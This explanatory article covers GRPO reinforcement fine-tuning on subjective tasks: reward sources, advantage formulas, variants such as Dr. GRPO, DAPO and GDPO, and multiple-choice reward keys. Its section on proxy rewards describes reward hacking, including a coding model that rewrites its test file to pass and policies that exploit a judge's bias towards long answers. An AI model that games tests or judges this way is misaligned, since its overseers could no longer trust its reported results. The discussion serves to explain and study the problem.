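# Reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO on subjective and open-ended tasks

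## Reinforcement fine-tuning and tasks without a single correct answer

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to write. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed it for mathematics, where software can check the final result. Researchers now apply it to dinner suggestions, personal advice and poems. These tasks have no single correct answer for software to check, so the scores must come from another source, and much of the training's success or failure depends on which source is used.

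### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asked twice what to cook tonight, it may suggest lentil soup the first time and an omelette the second. Together, the steps give every possible complete answer some probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is therefore the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

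A rollout is one complete answer that the policy produces during training, together with any reasoning it writes beforehand. The reward is the number assigned to that rollout. It usually covers the whole answer, so a 300-word reply gets a single number that doesn't show which sentences were responsible for it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with classical problems such as controlling a thermostat, where each action changes the situation and the agent collects rewards as it goes. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a complete episode normally consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

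Another difference is that the policy begins as a competent writer, whereas a thermostat controller may begin by switching the heater on and off at random. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the training as moving probability among answers that the model could already give. Many recipes add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps the language fluent. Lambert notes that some recent recipes for maths and code drop the penalty, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit. This kind of training is limited because an answer that the policy never samples can never earn a reward. OpenAI, in its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, written for a service that the company is now winding down, warns developers that a model with no success at a task cannot improve at it this way. Partial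 credit loosens the limit, since a near miss then scores higher than a hopeless attempt.

Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains a model on prompts that each come with a good answer, which the model learns to predict token by token. This works well when there is an answer worth copying. It suits poetry less well, because it pulls the model towards the words of one particular poem, however good the alternatives are. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score the model's answers, and the model learns from bad answers as well as good ones. This helps on open-ended tasks because, as Lambert points out, people and models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In practice, supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, to teach the model how to respond to a request at all, and reinforcement fine-tuning follows. However, the answers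 that reinforcement fine-tuning makes more likely are written by the model itself, and the score is the only check on their quality.

### Checks and opinions

Some tasks have answers that can be checked against a known fact. If the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20, an answer is right when its final number is 77, and a few lines of code can extract the number and compare. Programming tasks are usually checked with a unit test, which runs the model's program on an input and compares the output with the known correct one. Lambert compares these tasks with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A score for that explanation has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and it represents what a person, or a model imitating a person, would think of the answer. Two readers may give the same explanation different scores, such as 4 and 3 out of 5, without either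 being wrong.

A task can have many correct answers and still be checkable. For example, many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers correctly and pass the same tests. Other tasks are only partly checkable. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, checking the first letters doesn't show whether the poem is good. Trainers may also want to reward qualities besides correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper on errors in rewards, mentions style, consistency and length. Somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

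### Three ways to lack a single correct answer

Sometimes the right answer depends on the user. If someone asks for a quick dinner recipe, noodles in peanut sauce are a fine suggestion for most people but dangerous for a person with a peanut allergy. The standard can be strict, but it depends on who is asking, so the same recipe must score well for one user and badly for another. The reward therefore needs information about the user. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, built a set of simulated conversations for training on such cases, and they stress that most users never state their preferences outright. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email may reveal their eating habits in the email, and the policy has to infer the preference from the conversation. A reward based on the same inference would repeat the policy's mistakes, so the dataset stores the true preference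 with each question. That record has to be current, since a user who liked vegetarian recipes may want high-protein meals after taking up a fitness routine. It also has to separate the user's own tastes from those in a message that somebody else wrote.

Other tasks have many equally good answers. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better, though neither is wrong. A reward for poems has to recognise quality in forms that nobody anticipated, so comparing each poem with a reference poem works poorly. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of older automatic measures, some of which only count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. Two equally good poems should also get about the same score, because if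 the reward slightly favours rhyme, training can make rhyming a habit. A reward that scores each poem separately also doesn't measure variety, so the tenth goldfish poem about sunlight can score as well as the first.

People sometimes disagree about what makes a response good. For example, people who agree on every fact about housing may still want different replies when they ask whether a city should cap rents. One may want a recommendation, another may want the arguments on each side, and a third may count the wrong recommendation as a fault. Any reward for this task therefore reflects a choice about whose standard to apply or how to combine several. Averaging is the obvious way to combine them, but it can favor one group over another. If 60 out of 100 raters want a recommendation and 40 equally strongly do not, the policy that pleases the most raters gives everyone a recommendation. Lambert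 connects this difficulty to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many individual preferences into one collective decision. Well-known theorems in that field show that no method can meet every fairness criterion at once.

OpenAI advises developers to check whether conscientious experts independently reach the same answer, and to consider reframing the task if they do not. Strictly applied, this advice rules out the rent question as it stands. A trainer could reframe it by rewarding answers that accurately state the main arguments on each side, which raters could probably agree on more often. But the trainer would then have decided that a good answer to a political question is a balanced survey, and some users would disagree.

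A request for a wedding speech combines all of these difficulties. What makes the speech good depends on the couple, many different speeches could work, and the guests will disagree about how rude the jokes should be.

### Where the reward comes from

Rewards for such tasks come mainly from four sources. An answer key marks one option in a multiple-choice question as correct, and a simple rule checks whether the policy chose it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns writing tasks into such questions by showing the policy two existing answers and asking which is better. A reward model is trained on preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, to output a score directly. A judge is a language model that scores another model's answer, usually by following written instructions (papers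 also call it a verifier, a grader or a generative reward model). A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. Trainers can combine these sources with simple checks. OpenAI's grading tools, for instance, range from exact text matching to scoring by a model, and developers can combine several into one reward.

### Proxy rewards, noise and reward hacking

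The reward that training optimises, whatever its source, is a proxy for the quality that people actually want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the true reward is unavailable in practice, and that the feedback behind the proxy may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. How much the proxy differs from the true reward depends on the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observes that the two nearly coincide in mathematics, because an answer that matches the solution is almost always what the trainer wanted. They can differ more in coding tasks, where a model with access to the test file can rewrite it so that every test passes, and receive the full reward without solving the problem.

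Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands for, though some papers reserve the term for cases where quality falls. A standard example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats, is an agent in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that every proxy, except in trivial cases, can be exploited by some policy. The proof doesn't establish whether a given training run will find that policy. Lambert describes a common pattern in which quality improves along with the proxy for a while, then declines as the proxy keeps rising.

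Reward noise is random error that does not consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose the policy gives two kinds of dinner advice equally often. The short version deserves 6 out of 10, and the long version, which pads the same advice with generalities, deserves 5. One judge flips a coin for each answer to decide whether to add or subtract 2 points. The short answer then gets 8 or 4 and the long one 7 or 3, so the long one scores higher only when it gains points and the short one loses them. The short version therefore scores higher three times in four, and training gradually favours it. The policy cannot exploit the errors because nothing in the text predicts them, but they do make learning slower and less steady.

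Another judge makes no random errors but always adds 2 points to a long answer, so the long version gets 7 and the short one 6. The policy shifts towards long answers until it writes nothing else. Its average score rises from 6.5 to 7, while the average quality of its advice falls from 5.5 to 5. In a spot check, this biased judge would have looked better than the erratic one, because it scores every short answer correctly while the erratic judge is off by 2 points on every answer. How safe a judge is to train against therefore depends less on the average size of its errors than on whether they follow a pattern the policy can reproduce.

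A bias toward length is realistic. Li and colleagues report that scores from general-purpose reward models often track an answer's length more than its content. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while feedback from AI models has little noise but more bias. This is only approximate, since human raters also favor long answers and flattery, but it suggests that replacing people with a cheap, consistent AI judge replaces random errors with errors that a policy can learn.

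When two raters score the rent answer differently because they want different things, the spread in their scores looks just like noise. If a trainer averages it away, the reward fits the majority's preferences and is systematically biased for everyone else.

### From human preferences to checkable answers and back

Reinforcement fine-tuning began with human preferences. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play, and from 2019 researchers applied the idea to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method in 2022 (supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model trained on human preferences, then reinforcement learning against that model), and ChatGPT made it widely known later that year. Checkable rewards became the main focus in 2024 and 2025. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI coined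 the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much such training could improve models' mathematics and programming. But many chatbot requests have no answer that can be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI usage figures from 2025 in which writing makes up about a quarter of all messages and about 40 per cent of work-related ones. Through 2025 and 2026 researchers therefore applied the newer methods, including GRPO, to open-ended tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, describes the limits of both earlier approaches. Reward models cover a broad range of prompts but usually leave their criteria implicit, while checkable rewards are explicit and reliable but depend on reference answers or tests that open-ended tasks often cannot supply.

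## How GRPO turns a group of scores into a training update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a model for mathematics, introduced GRPO as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less computation. Both algorithms compare each score with a baseline, because a 7 out of 10 is a good result if the policy usually gets 5 on that prompt, but a poor one if it usually gets 9. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. GRPO has no critic and uses the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt as the baseline.

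This saving can hurt performance when each update uses few answers. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two algorithms on maths problems in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 answers. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO.

### From scores to advantages

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and the reward source gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes that rollout more or less likely:

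$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The update makes rollouts that score above average more likely, because their advantage is positive, and makes those below average less likely, because theirs is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a wedding speech scores above average, the update also reinforces any cruel joke in it.

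The formula doesn't require a checkable answer. The original experiment sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model, even though the questions were mathematical. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural fit for reward models, because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

### The clipped update

Training then changes the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that increases this objective:

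$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{L_{i,1} + \dots + L_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}, \qquad L_{i,t} = \min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

Here $L_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$, and $L_i$ is the average contribution of that rollout's $|y_i|$ tokens. The objective averages $L_i$ over the rollouts in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and sampled groups.

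The main quantity inside is a ratio of probabilities for token $t$ of rollout $i$:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability the policy now assigns to this token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{i,<t}$. The denominator is the probability it assigned to the token when it generated the rollout, so the ratio starts at 1. Raising the ratio increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative.

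The other ratio, $c_{i,t}$, is $\rho_{i,t}$ clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. This clip limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good answer started with a probability of 0.10, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12, because the minimum in the formula stops growing. The next batch starts from a ratio of 1, so probabilities can still move a long way over a full run. Clipping matters only if training takes several update steps on the same rollouts. The *DeepSeekMath* run took one, so every ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

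The last term is the optional penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where both probabilities are for the same token in the same context. This is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and was 0.04 in the original run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, add a reason why maths recipes can drop it: a reward model's scores become unreliable once the policy's answers stop resembling the reward model's training data, whereas a rule that compares final answers doesn't have this problem. By the same reasoning, there is a case for keeping the penalty when a reward model or judge scores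 open-ended answers.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

Suppose a judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, and let $q$ be the share of the group that it accepts. The average reward is $q$. An accepted answer is $1-q$ above the average and a rejected one is $q$ below it, so the variance is $q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q)$, and $\sigma$ is the square root of that. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

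With eight rollouts and one accepted, $q$ is 1/8 and the accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. If the judge accepts seven, each of them gets only 0.38. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it calculates the standard deviation gives 2.47 and 0.35.)

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Size of the group's update, $\sigma$ | The same without scaling, $\sigma^2$ |
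| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last two columns use a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For 0/1 rewards, the first update on a group points from the rejected answers towards the accepted ones, with $\sigma$ as its multiplier. Without the division by $\sigma$ (standard-deviation scaling), the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. The proof leaves out the drift penalty and applies before clipping has any effect.

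Other things being equal, an evenly split group moves the policy about 1.5 times as far as a group split 7–1. Without scaling it would move it 2.3 times as far, so scaling narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, repeats a common description of scaling when it says that 7–1 groups get the strongest signal and evenly split groups get very little. That is true of the one unusual answer in a 7–1 group, but not of the group as a whole.

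Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for one model. For very large groups, scaling raises the share of the total update that comes from very easy or very hard problems (success rates above 90% or below 10%) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%. Extra weight on hard prompts helps if the one accepted answer is good, but an answer the judge accepted by mistake gets the same advantage of 2.65.

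### Graded scores

Judges and reward models often give scores on a scale. Suppose three answers to one prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.41, and the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three answers to another prompt score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The standard deviation is about 0.041, but the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore weights the answers in both groups the same way when it updates the policy, even though the first group may contain a terrible answer and an excellent one, and the second may contain three answers that most readers couldn't tell apart.

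In general, adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This is useful when scores are subjective. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt 2 extra points, the group's average also rises by 2, so the advantages stay the same. It also doesn't matter if the judge scores recipes more leniently than poems, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

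A judge's preference between answers to the same prompt does not cancel. In the earlier dinner example, the judge's 2-point bonus for length lifts long advice from 5 to 7, above short advice that deserves its 6. In a group with four answers of each kind, the long ones get an advantage of 1 and the short ones get −1, the reverse of what they should get. The size of the bonus matters here only if it changes which answers score higher. A bonus of 1.1 points gives the same reversed advantages as a bonus of 2, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a 0.1-point lead the same advantages as a 1-point lead. A bonus of 0.9 does no damage, because the short answers still score higher.

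Wei and colleagues point out that 0-or-1 rewards limit this stretching, because the standard deviation of a mixed group of at most 16 rollouts cannot fall below 0.24. Graded scores have no such minimum. In two simulated control tasks with graded rewards, the researchers compared groups at the 95th and 5th percentiles of spread. For a simulated running robot, the wider spread was at most about three times the narrower one. In one version of a pendulum task, it was 657 times as large by the end of training. Scaling gave both kinds of group equal weight, and the scaled version of GRPO fell behind the unscaled one. But in a shorter version of the pendulum task, where spreads differed even more, scaling did no harm. So the distortion can be very large without always being harmful. These experiments didn't involve language models.

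### Groups with no spread

If every answer in a group gets the same score, whether high or low, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Software avoids dividing zero by zero by adding a tiny constant to $\sigma$ or by skipping the group.

Groups often receive identical scores, which give no training signal. If a judge accepts each answer independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is less than 1% when the judge accepts half of all answers, but 66% when it accepts 95%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 and gives almost everything a 4 also produces many groups with identical scores.

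In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nearly all groups are like this. They trained two small models only on maths problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the smaller model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the larger one. When they had the policy write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group, so that the rewards differed again, the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2. Adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward also helped, though less (29.6 and 40.2). This second method is closer to what a trainer could do for open-ended tasks, where a finer score can separate answers that all pass. But when they added zeros to the list of rewards, so that all the correct answers counted as above average, the larger model ended below ordinary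 GRPO in both versions they tried.

### Dropping the scaling: Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by $\sigma$. The advantage becomes $A_i = r_i - \mu$, so small differences in score now have small effects. The scores 0, 0.5 and 1 give −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.05, 0 and 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that this differs only by a constant factor from an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others. Subtracting the mean still cancels a judge's leniency, but how widely the judge spreads its scores now affects the training. If it spreads them widely on poems and narrowly on recipes, poems will dominate the training, even if the recipes differ just as much in quality.

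Dr. GRPO also replaces the division by $|y_i|$, which affects answer length, with division by a fixed constant. Under the original objective, a bad answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, so long bad answers are discouraged less per token than short ones. Short good answers are likewise reinforced more per token than long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared both versions on a small model and school competition problems. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy was about the same. The test changed both divisions together, so it provides little evidence about the effect of scaling alone.

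Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of dividing by $\sigma$ in a simulation that replaced the language model with a single adjustable success rate for each of 6,000 prompts. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that gap may come from step size, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for 0/1 rewards, so dividing by it makes each step at least twice as long at the same learning rate.

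### Resampling and looser clipping: DAPO

*DAPO* (2025) keeps the scaling but drops unanimous groups. It trains only on groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training for writing tasks, describes this as DAPO's key improvement. The extra sampling takes more computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

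The rule catches far fewer groups when scores are graded. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes it as a requirement that the rewards in a group differ. Scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 meet that requirement, and because DAPO still divides by $\sigma$, this group counts as much as any other. A trainer who uses a judge would need to set a minimum spread, which means deciding how small a difference in the judge's scores is worth learning from.

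DAPO also gives the clip separate lower and upper limits, $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, with the upper one further from 1. This helps rare tokens, whose probabilities can rise only slightly under a tight limit on the ratio. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A higher limit lets unusual words gain more probability when they appear in good answers. DAPO also weights every token in the group equally and penalises overlong answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that it drops the drift penalty as well.

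### Several rewards at once: GDPO

Rewards for open-ended tasks often have several parts, such as accuracy, tone and format. The usual approach is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can produce the same advantages from different combinations of scores. For example, if two answers are each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria and their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −1 and 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are still −1 and 1, even though the second answer now scores higher on both criteria instead of one. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each criterion and then adds these up, so the first pair gets −1 and 1 and the second gets −2 and 2. It then normalises these sums across the whole batch to keep them in a stable range.

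GDPO doesn't break every tie. If each answer in a group meets exactly one of two criteria, the two sets of advantages cancel and every total is still zero. The paper uses a case of this kind as an example of answers that GDPO can tell apart, but the arithmetic doesn't support that claim.

The main comparison used tool calling, in which a model has to request the right software function with the right inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the request was correct. The other, 0 or 1, checked whether the output followed a required format. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results:

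| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without scaling | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did best, though its lead was smaller on a 3-billion-parameter model (40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy, and 82.2% against 81.6% for format). Without scaling, the model became almost as accurate as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the format, scoring 0%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the format reward was too small. When four answers differ only in format, their scores spread much less than when they differ in correctness. Scaling enlarges that small spread, and without it the correctness reward dominates the batch. If so, scaling allowed the model to learn the format because it makes trivial differences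 count as much as large ones.

All of GDPO's experiments used rewards that software can check. When a judge scores the answers, normalising each criterion separately could give too much weight to a criterion on which the answers barely differ. If eight answers are about equally warm in tone, tiny differences in their warmth scores would count as much as large differences in accuracy.

A smaller weight may not be enough to control a criterion. In a maths experiment with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, cutting that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to competition problems exceeded the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the policy maximised it first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of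 overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Similarly, a trainer could reward a friendly tone in advice only when the advice is sound.

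## Rewards from multiple-choice answer keys

Checking a response against an answer key takes less compute than any other way of scoring it for GRPO. Open-ended tasks such as writing a wedding speech can use an answer key if the policy is asked to choose the better of two responses instead of writing one. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu start from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They shuffle the two answers, label them A and B, and ask the policy which is better. The policy reasons before giving a letter, and a rule assigns a reward of 1 if the letter belongs to the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers call this verifiable multiple-choice reformulation, or VMR-RLVR.

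Each rollout in this exercise is an argument about the same two speeches, and GRPO reinforces the arguments that end by choosing the preferred one. The policy never writes a speech, so its own speeches can improve only if what it learns from judging carries over to writing.

The method doesn't need a second model to score answers during training, and the same letter always earns the same reward on a given question. It is also hard to raise the reward through flattery, because the rule ignores everything except the letter.

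### The Baidu experiments

Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 triples (a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer) from three existing datasets. They removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time, because these would produce many unanimous groups. They trained the model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty.

For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward model that scored complete answers to about 20,000 general prompts, including role-play, creative writing and questions. Both methods used the same number of samples and the same amount of computation. The researchers then averaged scores on seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions:

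| Model | Before training | Reward model | VMR-RLVR | Difference between methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the first model. DPO trains on preference pairs without sampling rollouts, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Trained on the same triples, the model averaged only 33.77.

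The gains vary a lot across benchmarks. For the first model, nearly half of the total gain comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark on which it scored 39.41 with VMR-RLVR and 28.78 with the reward model. Another quarter comes from a creative writing benchmark. Judges score much of this kind of evaluation and may favor longer answers, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two methods produced answers of similar length.

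The first two models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer, while the third does not. On the third, VMR-RLVR scored higher on only four of the seven benchmarks and did worse on AlpacaEval (45.47 against 48.30). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. That is plausible, but they tested only one non-reasoning model, and it may also have had less room to improve. Its AlpacaEval score before training was 39.22, against 15.54 for the reasoning model of the same size.

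### Why the keys needed a reward model

In early runs, the researchers trained only on multiple-choice questions, and the policy's responses stayed far shorter than under reward-model training. A letter and a sentence of justification are enough to earn the full reward, so nothing encourages the policy to write a complete answer. To prevent this collapse, they added a second term to the objective:

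$$J = J_{\text{key}} + 0.1\,J_{\text{reward model}}$$

The second term is the average reward-model score for full answers to about 1,000 ordinary prompts. The weight of 0.1 has to multiply the objective, as it does here. If it multiplied the scores instead, scaling by their standard deviation would cancel it.

The best-performing method is therefore a hybrid, and its small term seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model twice with the same keys, changing only the source of the 1,000 ordinary prompts. The model averaged 40.76 with general prompts and 35.60 with prompts taken from the multiple-choice questions. This 5.16-point gap is larger than the hybrid's 3.29-point lead over reward-model training. The researchers didn't report a run with the small term alone, so it is unclear how much of the 40.76 came from the keys.

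The 35.60 run allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers also trained a model with the reward model on the same prompts. The hybrid's average was 1.75 points higher than that model's 33.85 and 1.83 points higher than DPO's. Both the hybrid and the reward-model version scored lower than the starting model on IFEval, a test of following instructions (69.32 and 67.28, down from 72.58).

### What a key records

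An answer key for arithmetic records a fact. A key for two wedding speeches records a preference, and it matters whose preference it is.

Magpie, one of the three datasets that Baidu used, relies on a reward model for its answer keys. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a paper on training reward models, a model called ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the preferred and rejected answers. Because the answers are fixed and scored before training, the policy can't exploit the reward model by producing strange new answers that it overrates. But any bias in the original scores remains in the keys. *Skywork-Reward* reports a suspected bias in ArmoRM, which often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones.

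Another of the datasets states the preference in a system message, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, took 66,000 requests and had GPT-4-Turbo write three system messages for each, every one describing what a particular user values. One message might describe a user who wants code that a beginner can follow, and another a user who wants the shortest working version. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote an answer to suit each message. To make a pair, the researchers picked one message, marked its answer as preferred, and used an answer written for another message as the rejected one.

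The rejected answer would therefore be good for somebody else. The key makes sense only if the question includes the system message, because neither answer is better without it. Training on the pair then teaches the policy to take the user into account. Jiang and colleagues' personalisation questions, mentioned earlier, similarly tie each key to a particular user's recorded preference.

Many preference labels come without such a reason. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than dull writing. The reward model also makes mistakes, some pairs are nearly identical, and some people would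 sincerely choose the other answer, so the disagreements don't show that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. But a reward rule that checks answers against a key treats every label as equally certain.

When a label is wrong, GRPO trains the model toward the wrong answer. Suppose six of eight rollouts choose the better speech, but the answer key lists the other one as correct. The two rollouts that chose the worse speech get an advantage of 1.73, and the six that chose the better one get −0.58. With the correct key, each advantage would have the same size but the opposite sign.

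### Lucky guesses

Even with a correct key, bad reasoning can earn the reward. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If all eight rollouts in a group guess, two are right on average. When exactly two are right, they again get an advantage of 1.73, although their reasoning may be no better than the others'. About 90% of groups of eight guesses affect training, because a group has no effect only when all eight rewards are the same.

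Over many such groups, the effects on the reasoning tend to cancel, because lucky guesses are no more likely to follow one way of reasoning than another. But the updates keep raising the probability of the correct option, so a policy that sees the same questions repeatedly may memorise the answers.

Guessing also weakens the signal from good reasoning. Suppose two of the eight rollouts reason soundly and choose correctly, while the other six guess. If every guess were wrong, the two sound rollouts would each get an advantage of 1.73. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the guesses, their advantage falls to 1.19 with four options and to 0.80 with two, as in VMR-RLVR. Sound reasoning still gets a higher average advantage than guessing, but with two options that advantage is less than half what it would be if every guess were wrong.

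A rollout can earn full reward even if its reasoning doesn't support the letter it chooses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with answer keys alone compares two recipes for herb tea, concludes that the first is better, and then answers B. If the key was B, this rollout earned full reward. The prompt may have contributed to the mismatch, because it asked for a number in one place and a letter in another.

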